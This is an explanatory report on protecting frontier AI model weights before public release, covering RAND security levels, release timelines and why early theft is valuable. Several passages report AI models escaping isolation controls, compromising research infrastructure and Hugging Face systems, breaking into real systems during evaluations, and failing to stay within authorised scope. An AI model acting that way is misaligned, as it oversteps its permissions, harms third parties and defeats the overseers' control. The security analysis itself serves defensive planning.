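# Protecting Unreleased Frontier AI Models Before Public Release

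## From training run to public release: what there is to steal

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The developer, usually a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, has the model for weeks or months before the public does. During that time it copies the model, trains it further, tests it, uses it internally and often gives selected outsiders access. Anyone who stole the model then would have capabilities that nobody could yet buy. Preventing such thefts is a computer security problem, and recently also a public policy problem, because governments have begun to treat the leading models as strategic assets. It is an open question whether developers should guard a model most closely before its release or equally closely for as long as it is valuable.

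### Weights, and what a thief still needs

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program specifies a sequence of calculations, and the weights determine what comes out of them. During training, software adjusts the weights little by little until the model's output fits the training data, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file, and possession of that file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. A thief therefore only needs to copy the file, and the developer, who still has the original, may not notice.

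To run a stolen model, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure of calculations into which the weights fit, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024). The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers know, and a thief might work it out from the arrangement of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, which would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens at that rate.

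Memory is a harder limit than price. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and the computers that run it must hold all of that in memory at once. This takes at least twenty specialised chips with 100 gigabytes each, which a company or a state can manage but most hobbyists cannot. The thief also needs software to load the weights and feed text to them, but a competent team could adapt one of the free programs made for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

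Stolen weights come without some of the safeguards that make a public model safe to sell. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they run filters, which are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. A thief who takes the weights leaves the filters behind on the developer's computers and can train away the refusals. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists large-scale distribution of the unrestricted model among the dangers of theft.

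The size of the weights gives the defender one advantage, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network (an egress limit). At ten megabytes a second, two terabytes of weights take about 56 hours to copy out. At a tenth of a megabyte a second, they take about 230 days, and the developer may well have released the model by then. An egress limit does little to protect the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

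### The stages of a model's life

A model begins with the main training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge body of text for weeks or months. Chips fail during the run, so the software regularly saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint. The last checkpoint of the main run already contains most of the model's general knowledge, though it continues text rather than following instructions.

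Post-training turns this raw model into a product. Developers train it on worked examples and on ratings of its answers, which shapes its skills, manner and refusals. This also produces more checkpoints, some of them without refusals. These versions are useful for testing, the next stage, because testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack program if it refuses to try. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations that intentionally ran them without cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar case, in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI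 models. Neither company reported a theft of weights in these incidents, but they show that the most dangerous version of a model can run on machines with a path to the internet.

Internal deployment often overlaps with testing. The developer's staff, and increasingly its software agents, use the model for their own work, sometimes long before any customer sees it. Some models then get a limited release to chosen organisations. At general availability, ordinary customers can use the model, normally through an API, an interface that sends their requests to computers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights.

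RAND groups protection work by environment rather than by date, and lists five: training, research, internal deployment, public API, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. The first three exist before any customer has access, and they remain after release because a developer keeps experimenting with a model it sells.

### Where the window opens and closes

The pre-deployment window runs from the first checkpoint worth stealing until the model is generally available. A checkpoint from the first days of training is worth nothing to someone who can download a better open-weight model for free. Later in the run, a checkpoint beats every open model, and later still one may beat every model on sale. The start of the window is hard to date because it also depends on the thief. A government that wants to run a model unobserved may settle for a less capable one than a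 commercial rival would. RAND left developers and policymakers to choose which models to protect, but suggested that they consider whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. It also raised the possibility of protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. That is sensible, since a developer learns what a checkpoint can do only by testing it, and the file already exists for some time before then.

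General availability is mostly a cleaner boundary. It ends the period in which the model's abilities are exclusive, although the weights stay secret. For an open-weight model, exclusivity and secrecy end on the same day, and RAND saw no further value in guarding particular copies after that. A limited release does not end the exclusive period. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI said that it was restricting the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The public still could not use these models, so a thief had as much to gain as before. But more people had logins, which raised the chance that an outsider might use a model without stealing its weights.

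Anthropic told reporters that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and gave "Model 2" as an example, which Axios described as stronger in its headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Read literally, the definition gives a model that is never released a window with no end. It makes more sense to end the window when the developer destroys the copies or when an equally capable model goes on sale, whichever comes first. Copies of an unreleased model may be easier to forget because there is no launch date to remind its owners of them.

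The most awkward case is a model that is only partly released. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, as the security blog rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 remains available by invitation only. The window has closed for the abilities that Fable 5's customers can use, but it is still open for those that the filters block, which a thief who copied the weights would also get.

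### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer can protect weights at any of these stages depends on who is trying to take them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to obtain weights, and had the experts estimate which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It used this work to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which adds measures to those of the level below.

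| Level | Attacks that protection at this level should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
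| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of these | The few most capable states, on the handful of targets that matter most to them |

Each security level demands much more than the last. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL4 requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must be stored on a network with no outside connection except where customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that the missing measures might take five years to develop, and that protecting an internet-connected model from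 the most capable states was not feasible. A model without customers has less need to be online, so a developer could in principle isolate it in a way it could never isolate a product, if it were willing to give up the convenience of using the model internally.

The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Placing a company "at SL3" is a judgement, and it matters who makes it.

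### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate comment from either company, according to the Reuters text in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). In her view, improving security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow model development.

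The Greek news site Newsit reports in *OpenAI και Anthropic* that Anthropic conceded it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires cooperation with government. OpenAI replied that securing its models is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. In that reply, OpenAI neither issued a denial nor gave the level of security it has reached.

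The anonymous claim has good support in Anthropic's case, because the company had said much the same itself. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 (ASL is its own scale, not RAND's), it aimed the security measures at attackers other than states. These measures included egress limits and two-person authorisation for sensitive actions. According to rud.is, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still left sophisticated insiders and states with chains of previously unknown software flaws out of scope, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The blog also notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls it listed. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a developer that leaves the more sophisticated ones out of scope would plausibly fall a little below that level, which is where the Financial Times placed Anthropic.

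The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. According to an earlier Financial Times report, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, the company had moved much of its proprietary technology onto offline systems by mid-2025 and let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval. These measures are serious, but they are consistent with SL3 and do not show whether OpenAI deserves a higher rating.

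### Has anyone stolen weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible if theft means a break-in, because both models, Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, leaked through people to whom the developer had given access.

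As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft appears to have become public since. The closest known case is an intrusion in April 2026, when contractors obtained a key to unreleased Anthropic models. They could use the models but did not reach the weights. The December reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic was about how exposed the two companies are and described no theft.

The public record is decent evidence against theft by leakers but weak evidence against theft by intelligence services. If someone posts stolen weights online, people find out quickly. A state that copies them for its own use has good reason to keep the theft secret, and RAND's government interviewees said that the great majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

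Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sought better evidence on 30 September 2026 by writing to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alexandra Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that the companies did not immediately respond and that few thefts of weights are publicly known, which is vaguer than saying none is confirmed. None of the five companies is known to have answered publicly. Khanna is in the minority party, and his letter does not compel a reply.

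A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on Chinese AI models followed on 20 November. Of its five headline findings, the closest to weight theft attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which suggests distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. None of the five concerns stolen weights. The report also has a classified annex.

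## How long models stay unreleased

Developers announce when they release a model, but rarely when it became worth stealing. Outsiders can therefore date only the end of most pre-deployment periods, and the lengths they calculate are minimums.

### Windows with known dates

Anthropic has published unusually detailed dates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could first use an early version on 24 February 2026, after the company had held it back for 24 hours to check that it was unlikely to damage internal systems. This was the first time Anthropic had arranged such a review. The limited release came on 7 April, 42 days after staff first had access.

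The real window was longer at both ends. Anthropic arranged the review because early signs during training suggested a very capable model, so the company probably had checkpoints worth stealing before 24 February. On 7 April, only a small group of partner organisations got access. According to rud.is, Anthropic held back general release until the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 were ready. Anthropic's joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. If customers could use Fable 5 from that day, they got it 63 days after the limited release and 105 days after the first internal use. Fable 5 is a later model, though, so these figures measure how long similar abilities took to reach the public, not how long one model file stayed secret.

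OpenAI has published less about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a rating for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. On 3 September it began rolling Astra out to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT customers and API developers access "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

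The rollout came 27 days after the warning, but Astra was in internal use before the warning. On 7 August OpenAI was already pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused some of the model's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use before staff could use Astra more widely as a coding agent, but gives no date for either stage.

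A third case came to light in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risk, published after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. The assessment covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* identifies both as a variant of Model 3, which means they were released six to fourteen weeks after training ended.

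OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had been running GPT-4 in a preview of its Bing search engine since February, but confirmed this only on launch day.

| Model | Earliest internal date made public | Limited release | General availability | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
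| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training ended) | 7 February 2023 (Bing preview) | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first staff use) | 7 April 2026 | None; Fable 5 followed in June | 42 days to limited release, about 105 to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 (already under test) | 3 September 2026 | Promised within days of 3 September, with advanced cyber abilities restricted | More than 27 days |
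| Claude Fable 5.2 | August–September 2026 (training of Model 3 ended) | Before 9 November; day not given | 9 November 2026 | 6 to 14 weeks |

Models seem to stay unreleased for less time than in GPT-4's day, but only the periods for GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 are measured from the end of training, and their developers may define that point differently. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, said the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally exist inside their companies for months before release. The 2026 dates are consistent with one to four months.

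Most of the missing dates are early ones. Neither company has said when these models first had a checkpoint worth stealing, which would be hard to date. But OpenAI could easily publish the first day of internal use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Developers also have a reason to withhold dates, since rivals can use them to judge how far along a developer is. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

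### Models held back

Anthropic's Model 2 has a start date for internal use but no planned release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. On the AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. It did much better than Mythos 5 on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, scoring 62.8% against 50.3%. Mowshowitz saw several good reasons not to sell it. Anthropic might have specialised it for internal work, or might think it too dangerous to sell or too useful to competitors.

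If a window closes when an equally capable model goes on sale, Model 2's probably closed on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 scored almost five points above Mythos 5.1 on the AECI, a bigger step than from Mythos 5 to Model 2, and Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. On this measure, Model 2 was exclusive for about four months, not much longer than a model that Anthropic had always planned to sell. A model that is never released still loses its lead once its successors overtake it. The oldest unreleased model on METR's list dates from 2022 and would now interest few thieves.

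Research ability is a possible exception. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so somebody who wanted an automated researcher would still prefer the early checkpoint, even though a close relative is on sale. The table lists the window for Fable 5.2 as closed, which is right for most purposes but not for automating research.

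OpenAI has held back at least two models in 2026, and less is known about them. Reuters, citing the WSJ, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. Cancelling the launch does not delete the weights, so GPT-6.1 Astra still needs protection.

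OpenAI has not named the other model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that it played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face and that the company has since deactivated it. Deactivating a model stops its use but doesn't necessarily erase the stored weights, which a thief could copy and run on other computers.

Models like these may become more common. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that the better a model is at research, the more its developer gains by keeping it internal, since selling it would give competitors the same help. The commentary's example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition and that the company did not plan to release for months. Model 2 fits the argument more closely, because Anthropic uses it for AI development and does not intend to sell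 it. But one model is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic still sells much of what it builds, as the release of a Model 3 variant shows.

### What a limited release changes

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. AI Frontiers had recommended a similar approach the year before, calling it an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require it to withhold the model from general sale, so the policy did not set an end date for the arrangement either.

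Glasswing began as a stage before general release and then became a permanent tier that gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5. OpenAI made a similar arrangement for Astra's advanced cyber abilities, offering them first to "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI told Forlini it would widen access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration", but it gave no date and declined to name the organisations.

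A limited release makes it easier for a developer to wait, because the company no longer has to choose between selling the model to everyone and getting no outside use from it. It can supply the customers it most wants to help, earn some revenue and learn how the model behaves before releasing it to the public. It is hard to prove that this lengthened any particular window. Anthropic wanted time to develop safeguards for its next generally available models, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed Astra's delay of some weeks to the pause after Hugging Face and to extra safety work. Both companies might have waited just as long without partners. Still, 63 of the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and Fable 5 came after the limited release, when outsiders had access to a model with no public equivalent.

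Each partner also adds logins that a thief could misuse. Stolen access is a smaller loss than stolen weights, but getting it takes much less skill, and the developer depends on its partners' security as well as its own. Outsiders may not know who the partners are. The Macedonian news site Denar.mk reported in *Anthropic шокираше* that selected partners had Fable 5.2 in preview for some time before its release. On release day, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof it had obtained with a "non-public Anthropic model". Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that this was Fable 5.2.

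### Why windows overlap

A developer does not wait for one launch before it starts on the next model. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, six days before it began to roll out Astra itself. Anthropic's August risk report described the company's position on 15 July, when Models 1 and 2 were both internal and, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, Claude Opus 5 was not yet out either. By October the data that Anthropic showed METR included three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

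Simple arithmetic explains why this happens. Let *r* be the number of models a developer releases per month and *W* the average window in months. The average number of unreleased models at any time, *N*, is then

*N* = *r* × *W*

If a developer releases a model every two months and each model spends four months unreleased, the developer has two unreleased models at any time, on average. Six models a year at four months each make 24 model-months, and dividing by twelve months gives two. This is an example of Little's law from queueing theory, which holds for long-run averages even if releases are unevenly spaced.

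The spacing of models affects whether the developer is ever without an unreleased model. If models arrive at regular intervals, the developer always has at least one unreleased model when the window is at least as long as the interval. If they arrive at random, there will be times with none. With an average of two unreleased models, the chance of having none at a given moment is e⁻², or about 14%. With an average of three, it is about 5%.

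The release rate leaves out models that never go on sale, so the formula should use the rate at which new models enter the window. Suppose the same developer also keeps back one model a year, and it takes a year for an equally good model to go on sale. The average number of models in the window then rises from two to three.

The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's recent models, although three is a small sample. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly five or six weeks apart. If each had a window of six to fourteen weeks, the range for Model 3, Anthropic would have had between one and two and a half unreleased models at a time on average. If each window lasted four months, as Model 2's did, the average would be about three. These estimates leave out Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 5, so the true figure is probably higher.

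Extra testing before release therefore makes security harder, because the developer has more unreleased models to protect at once. For a developer that releases a model every two months, each month added to the window raises the average number of unreleased models by 0.5. Releasing less often does not help if the windows grow in proportion. One release every four months with an eight-month window leaves an average of two models unreleased, the same as one every two months with a four-month window. This average counts all models equally, although a model that is about to be replaced by a better one is worth less to a thief than the newest. But the developer almost always has a new unreleased model, so a thief who misses one can wait a few weeks for the next, and a developer that planned to tighten its security only before each launch would have to keep it tight all year.

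## Why an unreleased model can be worth more to a thief

A thief who can wait a few weeks could buy access to a model once it goes on sale, which is far easier than breaking into a frontier developer. Stealing the model before its release therefore makes sense only if the thief gains something from having it early or wants abilities that the developer does not intend to sell to everyone.

### Abilities that nobody can buy

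When a model is on sale, anyone who wants its ordinary abilities can pay for them, so the price limits how much a thief saves by stealing it. That limit doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because outsiders can't buy access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 22 May 2026, six weeks after it was announced. Other companies and governments could have afforded the model but had no lawful way to use it.

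The extra value of an unreleased model matters only to thieves who know the model exists. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called on developers to be more open about unreleased models, but conceded that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The card helped outside researchers judge the risks, but thieves could also learn from it that Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems.

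### A longer lead over the alternatives

A thief gains little from a stolen model if a model almost as good is free. At any moment, the gain is the gap between the stolen model and the best model the thief could have used anyway. The total gain is this gap added up over time, until the alternative catches up.

Someone who wants to run a model without supervision can use an open-weight model instead of stealing one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

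Let *L* be this lag in months, and suppose that the theft happens *w* months before release. An equally good open-weight model appears *L* months after release, so the thief's lead lasts *L* + *w* months. If models improve at a steady rate *g* per month, the gap at the moment of theft is *g* × (*L* + *w*), and it shrinks at the same rate until it reaches zero. On a graph of the gap against time, this makes a triangle, and the thief's total gain *V* is its area:

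*V* = ½ × *g* × (*L* + *w*)²

The lead time is squared because an earlier theft makes the lead both longer and larger.

Suppose a thief has a lag of four months and steals a model on release day. The gain is half of 4², or 8 units, where one unit is a lead of one month's progress held for one month. If the thief copies the model three months earlier, at the end of training, the gain is half of 7², or 24.5 units, about three times as much. In both cases the thief has the same model and faces the same competition from release day onwards, so the extra 16.5 units all come from the three months before release.

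The lag depends heavily on the thief's alternative to theft. From release day, a thief who would be content with a customer's access has a lag of zero and would gain nothing by stealing the weights.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula depends on progress being steady, value being proportional to the gap, and the thief being able to use the model immediately. None of these is exactly true.

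A delay in getting the stolen model running reduces the gain from any theft, but it reduces the gain from late thefts by a larger share. If the delay is one month, the gain in the example falls from 24.5 units to 18 for the early theft and from 8 to 4.5 for the release-day theft, so the early theft is worth four times as much. If the delay is four months, the release-day theft is worth nothing, because an equal open-weight model is out by the time the stolen one works.

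This is another reason for egress limits. A limit of 0.1 megabytes per second would delay the thief for longer than the seven-month lead in the example, and by then the stolen model would be no better than a free one. A limit of 10 megabytes per second would delay the thief by little more than two days and would barely reduce the model's value to the thief.

A shortage of computers lowers the value of early and late thefts in roughly the same proportion, unless the thief spends months acquiring chips, which has the same effect as any other delay. For some purposes a thief does not need many computers. Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws for under $20,000. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the model wrote working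 attacks on Windows for roughly $2,000 each. Those costs are for runs on Anthropic's computers, and a thief would first have to find machines large enough to hold the model. But at similar costs, a thief with one working copy could probably do a good deal of damage.

Progress also comes in jumps. If the gap stays the same until one strong open-weight release closes it, the area on the graph is a rectangle, and the thief's gain is proportional to the lead time rather than to its square. The same is true of an ability that is either good enough or useless, such as writing a working attack. In the example, the early theft is then worth 7/4 as much as the late one, instead of 49/16.

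The table compares theft at the end of training with theft on release day, for different lags and windows. The seven-month window is GPT-4's, and the seven-month lag is AISI's upper figure for cyber tasks.

| Open-weight lag | Time from end of training to release | Early theft relative to release-day theft, if the gap closes steadily | The same, if the gap closes all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1.56 times | 1.25 times |
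| 4 months | 3 months | 3.06 times | 1.75 times |
| 4 months | 7 months | 7.56 times | 2.75 times |
| 7 months | 3 months | 2.04 times | 1.43 times |

Theft before release is worth more than theft on release day in every row, but the ratio varies a lot. It shrinks when open-weight developers fall further behind, because every theft becomes more valuable and the period before release accounts for less of the total. A jump by the developer has a similar effect, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most previous releases. If a model is seven months ahead instead of the usual four, theft at the end of training is worth about twice as much as theft on release day, though both are worth more than they would be with the usual lead. These ratios compare only value to the thief, and a security budget should also depend on how much each measure lowers the chance of theft.

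### Software flaws that nobody has repaired

A month's lead is worth more to a thief whose targets have not yet prepared for the new ability, as Mythos Preview showed. The calculation does not account for this because it treats a month's lead as equally useful at any time.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and either found nothing or wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model then screened the reports, and human experts checked the most serious ones before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

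The researchers reported thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. The fixed ones included a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine over the network. The model assigned most of the severity ratings itself, but human experts who reviewed 198 of the reports gave exactly the same rating in 89% of cases.

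Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. Given a set of flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find or exploit flaws, and the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

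A thief who had stolen Mythos Preview in March could have looked for the same flaws while almost nobody was repairing them. Anthropic's list of unrepaired flaws was also worth stealing, and it is much smaller than two terabytes of weights. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints, which don't help attackers now but will let Anthropic prove later that it had already found them.

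The limited release was meant to give defenders a head start. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Mozilla had repaired 271 in a single version of Firefox. Volunteers who maintain free software were slower, having repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that its count probably missed some fixes and that most of the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed. It also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

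The backlog persisted five months into the project. The security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed only 202 flaws, 0.8% of everything the project had found, and that only 9.8% had reached a maintainer. The share fixed is much lower than Anthropic's 75 out of 530 mainly because VulnCheck counted all the findings, including minor flaws and the great majority that Anthropic had not yet reported.

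This weakens the case for treating the period before release as special. Defenders were unprepared in February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model, and most of the reported flaws were still unfixed in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, while many devices have not yet installed it. Early theft gives a criminal a few months without competition from other attackers, but defenders need much longer than that to catch up.

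### Weaknesses in encryption

Defenders may need even longer to deal with weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In late 2026, unreleased models found two unrelated kinds of weakness, only one of which is public.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models produced the findings, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The main finding is an algorithm for quantum computers that attacks the mathematics behind two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats older attacks only at key sizes far larger than those in use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent reviewers called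 the attack completely impractical because the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. The agency identified neither the companies nor the algorithms, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the warning referred to the lattice papers.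 They noted that the NSA's guidance did not describe any algorithm as broken and left the lattice standards unchanged.

The companies answered that question three days later. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government's warning referred to these discoveries, which are unrelated to the lattice papers. According to the two companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

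Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which cryptographic methods are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, or which models found the weaknesses. The companies are also deliberately withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal" but could not give all the details, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The government's remedy suggests that the weaknesses are in the older methods that post-quantum cryptography replaces, but this is an inference.

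Outside cryptographers cannot check any of this from the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They have also tightened security around their most capable models. These steps are the best public evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously.

A thief who copied one of these models would not need the withheld methods. The thief could have the model look for the weaknesses again, knowing from the announcement that they exist. The search might fail, since the researchers may have contributed a good deal of expertise, but it would be more promising than before December.

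A stolen model could also remain useful for breaking encryption long after its public release. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can, so an attack found next year could expose messages sent this year. According to Matishak and Martin, a presidential order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. An unreleased model's lead over its rivals, by contrast, lasts months. Releasing the model would not make the ability generally available either, because both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping with such attacks.

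### Help with the thief's own next model

Some thieves may want to build models as well as use them. METR named two things they might take for this purpose, the weights and the developer's algorithmic secrets, meaning its training methods. Weights contain no description of these methods, but a competitor that takes only the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, which saves it the cost of the main training run. It can also have the model write training data for a new model, as Anthropic's staff already do with Model 2.

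A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross it, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Suppose a stolen model doubled the speed of the thief's research for as long as the thief's lead lasted. If that lead ended four months after release, a theft three months before release would give the thief seven months of extra progress, and a theft on release day would give four. If the model sped up research by only 25%, the gains would be 1.75 months and one month.

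The early theft is worth 1.75 times as much in both cases, less than the factor of three in the simple calculation. But the thief keeps this progress after better models have replaced the stolen one. A company that gains two months on its rivals keeps that lead unless they speed up too. These figures probably overstate the gain for most thieves, because research also needs chips for experiments, which a stolen model does not supply. A state or a large AI company with its own data centres has the most to gain.

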